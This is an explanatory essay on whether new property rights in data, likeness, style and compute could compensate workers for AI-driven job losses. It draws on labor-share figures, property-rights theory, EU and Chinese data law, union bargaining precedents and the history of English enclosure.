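# New property rights in data, likeness and compute as a response to job losses from AI

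## What would it mean to answer lost work with new property?

Most people of working age live mainly on wages, and artificial intelligence (AI) could lower the demand for their work. Some proposals would respond by giving people a claim on the data they produce, the style of their creative work, their face and voice, or a share of the computing power that runs AI systems. Unlike unemployment insurance, which pays a benefit to people who qualify, these proposals would give people an asset to own or sell. Judging them requires knowing what people lose when their work loses value and what sort of claim would replace it.

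### Wages, capital and the labor share

Economists divide national income into what people receive for working and what the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software, receive for owning it. The labor share is the percentage that people receive for working. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7 percent of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

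The split matters because far more people depend on income from work than on income from capital. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that each person has only one brain, so the capacity to work cannot be concentrated in a few hands, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. They cite Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The US figures are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded stock. The income figure includes some returns on capital, so it is an imperfect stand-in for wages, but the ordering is hard to dispute. Even if nobody loses a job, a shift from wages to profits therefore moves income, on average, from a wide group to a narrow one.

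Whether AI would move many such dollars depends on whether it helps workers or stands in for them. Growiec and colleagues treat the economy's total cognitive input, $S$, as a mixture of human work $H$ and AI:

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight, and $\omega$ measures how easily one ingredient replaces the other. If each ingredient earns roughly what it contributes, the ratio of labor's share of income to AI's share works out as

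$$\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_{AI}} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{H}{AI}\right)^{\omega}$$

AI capacity grows faster than human work, so $H/AI$ shrinks toward zero. If $\omega$ is negative (AI is a tool that needs a person to use it), the ratio then grows without limit, because people are the scarce input. If $\omega$ is positive (AI can do the job alone), the ratio falls to zero, even if AI progresses at the same speed.

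In this model, the owners of AI software keep their gains only temporarily. Software spreads quickly onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the bottleneck, and in the limit nearly all income goes to physical capital such as robots and compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models). This result requires AI to master *every* essential task. If some tasks still need people, workers move into them and labor keeps a stable share of income in the long run.

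Wages can fall without the labor share falling. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI competes directly with workers whose tasks it can do, such as customer service staff, translators and routine coders. Their wages cannot stay above the price of getting the same task from AI. As AI becomes more productive, that price drops and their wages fall in absolute terms, while total output grows. Pay rises faster than output for workers who build AI, and in step with output for doctors, teachers and managers. The model has no capital, so under competition all income is wages and the labor share cannot fall. In that economy, a tax on the workers who gain is enough to compensate those who lose. But in the fully automated economy that Growiec and colleagues model, hardly any workers gain enough to be taxed for this purpose, and people without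 capital need some claim on it.

### What the 2026 figures show

Measured job losses from AI are small so far. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also used a model that tried to capture the net effect, and estimated a drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is about 130,000 jobs a year, less than a tenth of one percent of US payrolls. The bank sees the drag in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has run 319,000 above trend since 2022, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

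Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that advises laid-off workers and tallies announced job cuts, counted 692,510 cuts announced by US employers from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 142,393 of them, about a fifth, to AI, up 160 percent from a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. The monthly figures for AI-attributed cuts vary widely, with 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. They probably reflect when a few large employers announce plans more than any steady replacement of workers.

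Employers themselves give the reasons for layoffs, and a company may cite AI because it sounds better than weak sales. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that does not yet do their work, a possibility Challenger's spokesman has raised. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

The labor share has fallen much further, but it began falling long before AI could have been the cause. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that it was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6 percent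 in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half.

Neither record low means that the average worker has become poorer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that real hourly compensation rose 0.7 percent over the year, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. These aggregate figures cannot show how much of that gap AI explains. Some more direct evidence comes from Europe, where a 2025 study by Minniti and coauthors, cited by Growiec and colleagues, found that AI development lowers the labor share across regions.

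The large losses are still conditional forecasts. Growiec and colleagues expect the labor share to collapse if machines come to do every economically valuable task better than people. They say this has not happened, and they call AI's economic impact outside narrow applications disappointing so far. They give no date or quantitative prediction. Employers' plans are somewhat more concrete. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. So the argument for new property rights rests mostly on what AI may do to work, and only a little on what it has already done.

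### What a property right contains

A property right is a claim over a thing that the law enforces against everyone. Lawyers often describe it as a bundle of powers. The owner of a house, for example, may live in it, keep others out, collect rent or sell it. A lease gives a tenant the power to live there for a time, and a mortgage gives a bank the power to force a sale if the owner doesn't repay the loan. A contract is weaker because it binds only the people who signed it. If an illustrator gets one AI company to agree not to use her drawings, that agreement gives her no claim against another company that uses them, whereas a property right would give her a claim against either.

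A legislature can grant some of the powers that make up a property right and withhold others. The power to refuse matters a great deal to someone who hopes to live off the right. Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed drew the classic distinction in a 1972 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Under a "property rule", an entitlement changes hands only at a price the holder accepts. Under a "liability rule", anyone can take it by paying a price that a court or public body sets. Plainer names for these are the *right to refuse* and the *right to be paid*. A homeowner can refuse any private buyer, but she has only a right to be paid if the government wants her land for a road. American songwriters likewise have only a right to be paid for cover versions. Once a song is out, others may record their own version without permission if they pay a fee that a federal board sets.

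A right to be paid, without the power to refuse, is weaker than a right to exclude, but it removes the need to bargain with every owner. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a town that wants a park on land divided among a thousand owners. Each owner has reason to hold out for more, so the park may never be built even if everyone would gain from it. AI involves many more people. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Meta's Llama 3 model learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). No company could negotiate with every person who wrote some of them. Under a right to be paid, however, the holder doesn't control the price. If the fee is too low, the holder can lobby for a higher one but cannot refuse permission. A bare right to be paid is not strictly property, since it lacks the power to exclude, although proposals often use the word for both rights.

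A new property right could also be either tradable or inalienable. A *tradable* right is one its holder can sell or license to someone else, while an *inalienable* right, such as the right to vote, always stays with its holder. The holder of a tradable right can turn it into cash or borrow against it. But a person who has just lost a job and owes rent is in a weak bargaining position, and may sell early and cheaply to someone who can wait. For this reason, Growiec and colleagues hold that if every citizen received a share of the economy's capital, the shares would have to be non-transferable, or their effect on inequality would collapse. Holders would then be unable to sell their shares even in an emergency. One compromise is a right that people may license for a few years but never sell.

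### Data, style, likeness and compute

The proposals concern four different things. *Data* includes the location records from a commuter's phone, which a navigation company pools with millions of others to predict traffic. It also includes training data, which is the text, images, recordings and records of behavior that an AI model learns from. *Style* is the recognizable manner of a creator's work rather than any particular work. An image generator can produce pictures in an illustrator's style that she never drew. *Likeness* covers a person's name, face and voice, as when software narrates an audiobook in the voice of an actor who never read it. A right to *compute* might be a yearly allowance of time on data-center machines. One household might use its allowance to run an AI tutor, while another might sell it.

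Compute differs from the other three because a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. The others are *nonrival*, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up. A thousand companies can train models on the same photograph, for example. Scarcity gives land and machines much of their price, but the law has to create scarcity in nonrival things by letting somebody refuse permission to use them. If Growiec and colleagues are right that income will drift toward scarce hardware, compute looks like the most promising of the four to own, though their model does not treat data separately and so cannot be used to estimate what data would earn.

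### Property or a check from the government

Taxes and transfers could also deliver the same sums to people who lose work. Growiec and colleagues show that a tax on capital, paid out equally to everyone, can produce the same distribution of income as giving everyone a share of the capital itself. Advocates of property argue that it lasts longer. A legislature can shrink a benefit in its next budget, but a government that takes property normally owes compensation. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), when it held that a worker who had paid into Social Security, the public pension system, had no accrued property right to the benefits. A tax also leaves the capital with a few owners, who have reason to hide it, move it abroad or, as Growiec and colleagues speculate, lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Taxes are easier to enact,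 however. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass a tax bill by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, but a later majority can repeal it the same way. The durability argument is plausible but easy to overstate. Social Security has survived since 1935 without the protection of property law, presumably because so many voters depend on it.

Each of the four rights therefore faces three tests. The first is whether legislatures or courts will create it, given who would gain and who would have to pay. The second is whether it will replace a noticeable part of an ordinary wage and not only enrich people who are already famous. The third is whether its holders will have the power to turn down a bad offer and still get by, or whether bargaining power will pass to whoever buys, licenses or collects on their behalf. A right can pass one test and fail another.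 A songwriter earns fees from cover versions but cannot refuse to let them be recorded. A bus driver may have an absolute right to keep his voice out of advertisements but never earn anything from it, because no advertiser wants to use his voice.

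## When do societies create new property rights?

Economists usually explain new property rights by the value of a resource, not by people's need for income. The American economist Harold Demsetz gave the best-known version of this explanation in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). He argued that people create a property right once a resource becomes valuable enough to justify the cost of defining and policing the right. If he was correct, falling wages alone would not lead to new property rights.

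### Demsetz and the fur trade

Suppose anyone may hunt beaver in a forest. A hunter who kills a beaver keeps the whole pelt but leaves fewer beaver for everyone who hunts there later. Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality. A hunter who spares a breeding pair gains almost nothing, because somebody else may kill it the next day. If one family had the exclusive right to hunt there, it would bear the losses from overhunting and benefit from restraint. But exclusive hunting grounds take work, since people have to agree on boundaries, mark them and keep others out. While pelts are worth little, the losses from overhunting are too small to justify this work, so people put up with them. When a new market or technology raises the value of pelts, the losses grow until boundaries are worth establishing.

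Demsetz took his evidence from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who had studied the Montagnais, an Indigenous people living around Quebec. Jesuit missionaries who described them in the 1630s and 1640s recorded no private holdings of land. At that time, the Montagnais hunted mostly for food and for the few furs their families wore. European traders made furs far more valuable, and hunting increased sharply. By the early eighteenth century, groups of hunters in the region were claiming exclusive tracts about two leagues square. An account from 1723 describes hunters cutting their crests into trees to mark their grounds, and by the middle of the century the allotments had become fairly stable. On the Labrador Peninsula, families retaliated against trespassers. Some divided their territory into quarters, hunted a different one each year, and kept a tract in the center as a reserve.

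He also described the southwestern plains, where no such rights appeared. The region had no animals of comparable commercial value until Europeans brought cattle, and grazing animals wander over huge distances, so keeping them on one family's land would have been very difficult. The theory predicts open hunting where property rights would bring little benefit and be hard to maintain.

The legal scholar James Krier put the argument more formally. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, writes $v$ for the net benefit of an arrangement once it is in place and $c$ for the cost of setting it up. People discard any arrangement for which $v < c$, and from the rest they choose the one with the largest $v - c$. (The benefit arrives year after year while the setup cost comes once, so $v$ has to be the value today of all the future benefits.)

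The fur-trade example now looks weaker than it once did. Leacock herself reported that a hungry hunter could kill beaver on another family's land if he did not sell the fur. Krier cites research showing that beaver numbers fell sharply after the trade arrived, so the territories did not prevent overhunting. *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (Carlos and Lewis, 1999) compares three Hudson's Bay Company trading posts. At Fort Churchill, where the company was the only buyer, rising fur prices in Europe barely changed what it paid hunters, and the beaver survived. At Fort Albany and York Factory, competition from French traders pushed up the price, and hunters depleted the stock. Carlos and Lewis think it crucial that Native hunters had no well-defined property rights to the beaver. These posts were a long way from Quebec, so the finding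 doesn't overturn Leacock's chronology, but it does mean that higher prices can lead people to use up a resource before anyone has organized to own it.

Krier's more basic objection is that Demsetz never explains who creates the right. In Demsetz's account, hunters who cannot agree to kill fewer beaver do agree to divide the whole forest, which looks like the harder negotiation. A rise in a resource's value also doesn't have to lead to individual ownership. A community might close the forest to outsiders and keep sharing it, limit the hunting season, or do nothing because no alternative is worth the effort and expense.

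### Who gets the right

If governments create most property rights, the people who can influence governments will probably have a large say in who receives them. Levmore (2002), in *Two Stories about the Evolution of Property Rights*, argues that nearly every move toward private property has two plausible explanations. The optimistic one is that the right reduces waste, and the other is that an organized group has obtained something valuable at everyone else's expense. A city that limits the number of taxi licenses, for example, might be reducing congestion or protecting existing license holders. Levmore thinks it is usually hard to know which explanation fits.

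Fisheries offer a way to compare the two explanations. Since the 1970s, economists have urged governments to give fishers tradable quotas, each a right to a fixed share of the season's catch. Wyman's *From Fur to Fish* (2005) examines why the United States was so slow to adopt them. By 2002, only eleven federal coastal fisheries had switched to quotas or something similar. If Demsetz were right, rising fish prices should have preceded the switch. Wyman found "only modest support" for this, and much stronger evidence that fights over who would get the quotas had delayed them. The government gave quotas away free, so whoever received a large share at the start would collect most of the gain if quotas rose in value. Regional councils, the national fisheries agency, the courts and a few coastal senators could all delay a plan, and Congress suspended new quota programs for six years, partly because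 of a dispute between interests in Alaska and Washington State.

The Alaskan pollock fishery overcame these obstacles because a small group had the money and the motive to lobby for quotas. About ten companies ran ships that both caught and processed fish, and some of them began lobbying in the early 1990s. A guaranteed share would let them fish more slowly and use fewer ships. They bore the initial cost of organizing and gave up part of their fleet's historical catch to win acceptance from others. Wyman calls her conclusions tentative because she studied only eleven fisheries and could not hold other factors constant.

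The case of fishing crews is more relevant to workers facing AI. By 1995, the halibut and sablefish catch off Alaska had become valuable enough for regulators to turn it into property through quotas. They gave quota to people who owned or leased vessels, creating 4,828 initial rights holders in the halibut fishery alone. Deckhands who had only worked on the vessels got none, and a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to this allocation in 1996.

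### Inputs that AI makes valuable

AI is raising the value of many things that nobody had bothered to assign to an owner. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, call them "contestable inputs". Their examples include online text and images, genetic data, facial expressions, the airspace over a city where drones could fly, and street noise that could train a model to recognize sounds. Cities need few rules about delivery robots on sidewalks until there are enough robots to get in the way of pedestrians. When a technology makes such an input valuable, companies start using it under existing rules, other people claim it, and courts or regulators have to decide between them.

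Online content has gone furthest along this path. The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Beraja and Yuchtman suspect that AI companies were counting on courts and regulators to approve what they had already done. They also note that the output of language models has become a contested input, because a rival can train a cheaper model on it, and they see irony in OpenAI trying to stop others from using its material without permission.

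Beraja and Yuchtman discuss job losses in a separate part of the chapter, where the remedies are retraining, social insurance, a basic income and taxes that slow automation. None of these gives workers a property right. The separation makes sense under their theory and Demsetz's, because in both the rising value of an input triggers a new right, and a falling wage alone does not.

A copywriter might experience both changes at once. Her labor loses value because a model can write the same advertisements, while the thousands she has already written gain value as training data. A new right over training data could compensate her for part of the loss if she owns those advertisements, but if her clients own them, the right goes to her clients. A warehouse worker whose job a robot takes may never have produced anything that an AI company wants, in which case nothing he supplies has risen in value.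 His lost wages could still lead him to vote for a party that promises help, but a government can provide that help with a monthly payment instead of a new property right.

A valuable input doesn't automatically become property, either. *Data as the New Oil* (Farronato 2025), a comment on the chapter, lists reasons why data is harder to own than oil. Data is nonrival, a buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and a platform and its users often create the data together. In Krier's notation, $c$ is large. Farronato adds that established companies often have the lobbying resources to influence regulators. When Australia in 2021 and Canada in 2023 made news aggregators such as Google News pay for the journalism they displayed, the payments went to publishers and not to readers, whose clicks also had value to the aggregators.

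### Three attempts to create rights in data

The European Union created a right in databases through a directive in 1996. Before then, British copyright protected databases that had taken a lot of work to compile, while most of continental Europe required some originality. The directive applied the stricter standard to copyright everywhere and created a separate right for unoriginal databases that had required a substantial investment. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from copying or reusing all or a substantial part of the contents, and a substantial new investment extends the term. The right to a directory of plumbers, for example, belongs to the company that compiled it, not to the plumbers listed in it.

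The EU created the database right to encourage investment and catch up with the United States, which produced far more databases. According to the European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), the largest international directory of databases listed 3,092 entries from the EU in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had no proven effect on production. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) reached the same conclusion but warned that the evidence was thin. It counted 4,684 European databases in 2013 and 14,604 American ones, though the US Congress had considered several bills for a similar right and passed none. Directory entries are a crude measure, because a huge medical database counts the same as a short list of hotels. Still, the comparison is hard to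 reconcile with Demsetz's theory, because databases were becoming more valuable on both sides of the Atlantic but only the EU created the right.

The right has survived because its holders want to keep it, and it is hard to argue that it exists because it reduces waste. In 2005 publishers told the Commission that the right was crucial to their business. The Commission had listed repeal among its options but expected considerable resistance. By 2018 most owners who answered a survey said the directive had not influenced their decision to invest, yet owners generally thought the right should be broader. Three quarters of respondents from universities and research thought the directive struck the wrong balance between makers and users.

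In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the database right by ruling that money spent on creating data, such as a racing authority's lists of runners, does not count toward the investment required for protection. A company must invest in obtaining, checking or presenting data. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection* (2018) therefore assumes that the right does not apply broadly to AI or to data that machines generate as a by-product.

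In January 2017 the Commission suggested a "data producer's right" that would have covered much of this machine data. The owner or long-term user of a device could have controlled the non-personal data it generated. A farmer who leased a harvester, for example, might have licensed its soil readings to a seed company. The idea came mainly from inside the Commission, and no industry supported it as publishers had supported the database right. Manufacturers already controlled the data through the design of their machines and through contracts, and a right for their customers threatened that control. Scholars at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich objected that companies needed no extra incentive to collect data. The Commission dropped the idea in 2018, after a consultation in which businesses cared more about getting access to data than about owning it.

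The European Commission later reviewed the database right alongside the Data Act, a 2023 law that has applied since September 2025. The Data Act gives the farmer access to the harvester's data and lets him pass it to another company, such as an independent repair shop. It also says that the database right does not cover data from connected products. The value of industrial data had risen, and the EU responded with a right of access and ruled out one form of exclusive control. Demsetz's theory could explain this, since manufacturers already kept others out and a property right would have added little. But the interest-group explanation fits at least as well, because the people who stood to gain, such as farmers and drivers, were scattered and mostly unaware of the proposal.

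In China, the Communist Party's leadership initiated the creation of data rights. In 2019 it added data to its official list of factors of production, alongside land, labor and capital, and in December 2022 the Party and the government issued twenty policy points on data. These divide control of data into a right to hold it, a right to process and use it, and a right to trade the resulting products, but don't specify who owns it. A delivery company might hold records of its trips, let a second company analyze them, and leave a third to sell traffic forecasts based on the results. The stated principle is that those who invest and contribute should benefit, and in practice the rights go mostly to companies that collect or process data. People whose behavior produced the records keep their rights under privacy law, including the power to withhold consent for many uses. The policy also includes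 exploring ways for individuals to share in the value, but it sets no rate and doesn't specify who must pay.

Companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts since January 2024. Several cities and provinces register data and issue certificates, and some banks have accepted them as security for loans. But at the start of 2026, the national legislature had not yet written the three rights into a statute. A certificate was therefore useful evidence of a claim, but it did not give its holder ownership enforceable against everyone. Companies whose data a rival had taken relied largely on the law against unfair competition, which since October 2025 has expressly banned obtaining a competitor's data by fraud, coercion or breaking through technical protections.

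Publishers in Europe wanted to defend a right they already had, and China's leaders wanted to advance an industrial policy. Workers in neither place asked for or received rights in data as compensation for lost jobs.

### Workers who won a share of the machine

Some workers have nonetheless obtained a share of the money from the technology that threatened them, as American musicians did in the 1940s. Records played on radio stations and jukeboxes were replacing live bands, so the few musicians who made the records were helping to put the rest out of work. James Petrillo, the president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered members to stop recording from August 1, 1942. Record companies had stockpiled recordings and could still use singers, who belonged to other unions, but the stockpiles ran down. Decca settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia settled in November 1944,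 after the union had refused to end the ban despite an order from the National War Labor Board and a request from President Roosevelt.

The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on every record they sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on the most expensive. The money went into a fund that hired musicians, many of them short of work, to give free public concerts. Musicians had no personal claim to the royalty, whether they had played on a hit record or lost a job in a hotel band. They received money from the fund only if it hired them for a concert. The original arrangement lasted only a few years, because the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 prohibited employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. The musicians stopped recording again for most of 1948 and won a replacement fund with an independent trustee, which still pays for free concerts today.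 By the late 1950s, studio musicians in Los Angeles were so angry about the money from their recordings going to other people that some of them set up a rival union.

Machinery that could load ships with far fewer workers threatened jobs on the West Coast docks. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union had resisted it for years with rules that required large crews and repeated handling of cargo. In October 1960 the union agreed to give up many of those rules, and employers agreed to pay $29 million into a fund by the middle of 1966. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement promised that fully registered longshoremen would not lose their jobs to machines, and guaranteed their weekly earnings if machines reduced the available work. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks received $7,920, more than a year's pay for most Americans at the time.

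The agreement covered more than ten thousand fully registered men. It left out casual workers and the partly registered "B men", who did the same work when there was enough of it. Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s that the earnings guarantee was hardly needed, and the employers saved several times what they had paid. The two sides renewed the deal in 1966 with more money for retirement. It expired in 1971, as shipping containers were transforming the ports, and the union went on strike for 134 days.

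Film actors faced competition from their own past work. Television stations were filling their schedules with old films. Studios collected large sums for these, but actors got nothing. In 1958, for example, the entertainment company MCA paid $50 million for Paramount's films from before 1948. The Screen Actors Guild struck for six weeks in the spring of 1960 and won residuals, which are payments for the reuse of a performance. Actors in films made from then on would share 6 percent of what the studio earned from television, after a deduction for distribution costs. For films made between 1948 and 1960, the studios made a single payment of $2.25 million toward a pension and health plan. Actors in older films got nothing. Studios still pay residuals today, and actors' unions have extended them to video and streaming. In recent contracts, the unions have also added terms on digital replicas.

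None of these groups won property in the strict sense, because their contracts gave them a right to be paid but no right to refuse. An actor, for example, can't stop a television station from showing her film again. Residuals are still the closest precedent for a personal claim on a machine's output, since the individual performer receives them for as long as the film earns money.

### The power to stop production

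In all three cases the new technology was bringing in money that a union could claim, as Demsetz's theory would predict. But new money alone was not enough for Britain's handloom weavers. Britain had about 240,000 of them in the 1820s, when power looms were spreading through the cotton industry and making their owners rich. A weaver in Bolton who had earned around 25 shillings a week in 1800 earned less than 6 by 1830. Weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, which it rejected in 1808 and again in 1835, and a royal commission eventually told them, in effect, to find another trade.

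The weavers worked in scattered cottages, almost anyone could learn the basic craft, and unions were illegal until 1824. Their greatest weakness in bargaining was that factories could run power looms without them. If every handloom weaver in Lancashire had stopped work, the factory owners would have sold more cloth. The musicians could stop the supply of new band recordings because records still required people to play on them. Longshoremen could hold up every major American port on the Pacific, where each day in port cost a shipowner money, and the studios could not finish films without actors. Unlike the weavers, these workers were also fairly few, and their unions controlled who did the work.

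A neater comparison is the same musicians' union's earlier failure to win a royalty when sound films arrived in the late 1920s. American theaters dismissed roughly 20,000 musicians who had accompanied silent films, and the union bought newspaper advertisements against "canned music." Theaters no longer needed orchestras, and a small group of players in Hollywood could record the music for the whole country. By 1942, the union had learned to use its hold over the musicians who made recordings to win concessions for those the recordings replaced.

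Three successes are too few to show how often stopping work succeeds, and a strike that comes too late can be useless. In January 1986, nearly 6,000 print workers struck at Rupert Murdoch's newspapers in London. Murdoch had already equipped a new plant in Wapping that could produce the papers without them. He dismissed the strikers and kept publishing, and the unions gave up a year later without recovering the jobs. The longshoremen, by contrast, had bargained while employers still needed large crews.

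AI creates the same problem of timing. If AI companies still want new work from voice actors or programmers, those workers can withhold it, and might also try to withhold their data. Translators whose clients already accept machine output are in a position closer to the weavers', and more workers will join them as the technology improves. The workers with the strongest case for compensation will therefore often have the least power to demand it. They could turn to elected politicians instead, as the weavers did, and most workers can now vote. Beraja and Yuchtman expect more political pressure to help highly paid professionals displaced by AI than to help displaced drivers, because professionals have more influence, even though the economic case for helping them is weaker.

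## What did the enclosure of common land do to those who used it?

Enclosure converted land that people held or used in common into exclusive private property. Parliament approved thousands of landowners' petitions to enclose their villages in the decades around 1808, when it rejected the handloom weavers' petition. Enclosure is a natural comparison for new rights in data because it created valuable property and left many people who had used the land with no share of it.

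### From petition to award

In 1750, more than a third of English parishes (typically a village and its surrounding land) had land that was not private property in the modern sense, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Farmers owned strips scattered across large open fields, and after the harvest villagers with grazing rights could let their animals feed on the stubble. Villagers also used common pasture, woods and rough ground, where they kept cows, cut turf and gorse for fuel, and dug clay and stone for building. Custom and local manorial courts limited much of this use.

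Enclosing a whole parish by private agreement required every landowner's consent, but an act of Parliament allowed the owners of most of the land to overrule the others. According to *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024), landowners hired a lawyer to draft a bill, discussed it at a public meeting, and fixed the petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament the bill and a list of every landowner, with the value of each holding and whether its owner consented, dissented or stayed neutral. By convention, the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value had to agree, although Parliament set no official figure until 1836 and sometimes accepted less. Counting by value favored large owners, since one squire with 800 acres could outvote forty farmers with five acres each if all the land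 was equally good. Villagers who owned no land had no vote.

A committee of members of Parliament, mostly from the same county or its neighbors, checked the bill against a long list of legal requirements and heard objections. About one bill in five failed. If a bill passed, commissioners (usually three) and a surveyor mapped the land and held meetings where people presented their claims. The commissioners' final award divided the land into compact private plots and ended the common rights. In the village of Kingston Deverill, the commissioners first met in June 1782 and made their award in August 1785.

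A farmer could prove that he owned a strip of land much more easily than a widow could prove a right to gather fuel. Heldring and colleagues note that not all rights earned compensation, though nobody seems to know how many users received nothing. Judges had already limited villagers' claims in *Gateward's Case* (1607), holding that people could not claim pasture on another person's land merely because they lived in the village. A grazing right usually belonged to a particular house or farm, so if a laborer rented a cottage and kept a cow on the common, the commissioners would normally compensate his landlord.

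Small owners often received land they couldn't afford to keep. Landowners shared the cost of lawyers, surveys, roads and fences in proportion to their holdings, and the total averaged at least £12 an acre. A farmer with 20 acres might owe £240 at once, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. After the enclosure of Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 percent of the parish.

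Most historians now think enclosure involved little corruption, though Marx called it robbery. The commissioners were careful to follow the law, but the law gave very little weight to the claims of customary users.

### Harvests and rents

*The Enclosure of Open Fields* (McCloskey, 1972) cites an estimate that landowners enclosed 6 million acres by act of Parliament, nearly a fifth of England. They may have enclosed another 8 million by private agreement, but that figure is little more than a guess.

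The effect of enclosure by act on farming is hard to measure because the parishes that used an act differed from those that did not. Many of the parishes without an act had already enclosed piece by piece and had little left to gain. Heldring and colleagues therefore looked for an element of luck in which parishes enclosed. For each parish, they calculated the success rate of enclosure petitions from the 350 nearest parishes. Neighboring parishes faced committees with similar members, and some committees were stricter than others. A parish in an area with lenient committees was more likely to enclose, for reasons that the economists argue had nothing to do with its soil or farmers. They checked that local success rates were unrelated to earlier wealth, population or suitability for wheat.

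Heldring and colleagues estimate that enclosure by act of Parliament raised wheat yields by about 45 percent. They estimate that it also raised inequality in the value of landholdings, increasing the Gini coefficient by 0.22, against an average of 0.74. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022), a summary of the research, gives this as a 30 percent increase. The study covers every enclosure act between 1750 and 1830, but usable harvest records survive for only about 3,641 of England's roughly 15,000 parishes, and 1,163 of those with records had enclosed by act.

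The 45 percent figure has a wide margin of error, from roughly 8 to 82 percent, and it applies to parishes where the committee's leniency decided whether enclosure went ahead. The average effect across all parishes was 75 to 78 percent smaller, which would make it 10 or 11 percent. Enclosure acts also built roads and consolidated scattered strips, so Heldring and colleagues warn that their results don't isolate the effect of private ownership.

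Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. He used records of 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young collected on tours of England in the late 1760s. From these, he calculated what each farm earned after paying for labor, animals and everything else except land. On open-field farms, rent took only about a third of this surplus. After rent and taxes, farmers there kept £1.22 an acre, compared with £0.24 on enclosed farms. After adjusting for prices and land quality, Allen found no gain in efficiency from enclosing open fields used for crops. Enclosure ended old leases, and landlords could then negotiate new ones at much higher rents. He argues that these higher rents mostly moved money from farmers to landowners. In later work, he found that wheat yields were just 1.9 percent higher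 in enclosed parishes.

Young planned one of his tours after meeting landlords at the York races, so his sample was not random. It also left out the heaviest clay soils and districts of permanent pasture, where enclosure may have helped more. Heldring and colleagues think that Allen's method understates the gains because it does not correct for parishes choosing whether to enclose. But the gap between the studies is smaller than it looks from their headline numbers. Heldring and colleagues followed individual plots over time and found that rents rose by about a quarter, which by one standard method implies a productivity gain of only 7.5 percent. A modest average gain, with much larger ones in some villages, fits both sets of evidence reasonably well. The studies also agree that large landowners did better than everyone else.

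### What families lost

The Gini figure leaves out many of the poorest users. Heldring and colleagues calculated it from records of people who owned or farmed at least one plot. A laborer who grazed a cow on the common but farmed no plot is not in those records, so his loss could not affect the measured rise in inequality.

The historian Jeanette Neeson studied villagers like him in *Commoners* (1993), a book about common rights in Northamptonshire. An earlier version of the enclosure paper, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022), reports her finding that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that stayed open. Neeson also described what ordinary villagers got from the commons, including fuel, berries, and grazing for cows and geese. Much of this was never sold, so it left few traces in records of rents and wages.

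In a 1990 article, the economic historian Jane Humphries showed that women and children did most of this work. She estimated that if a family could keep a cow, its milk might be worth about half a farm laborer's wage. Enclosure therefore made families more dependent on the man's earnings. Even Young, who had spent decades promoting enclosure, wrote in 1801 that nineteen out of twenty enclosure acts had injured the poor.

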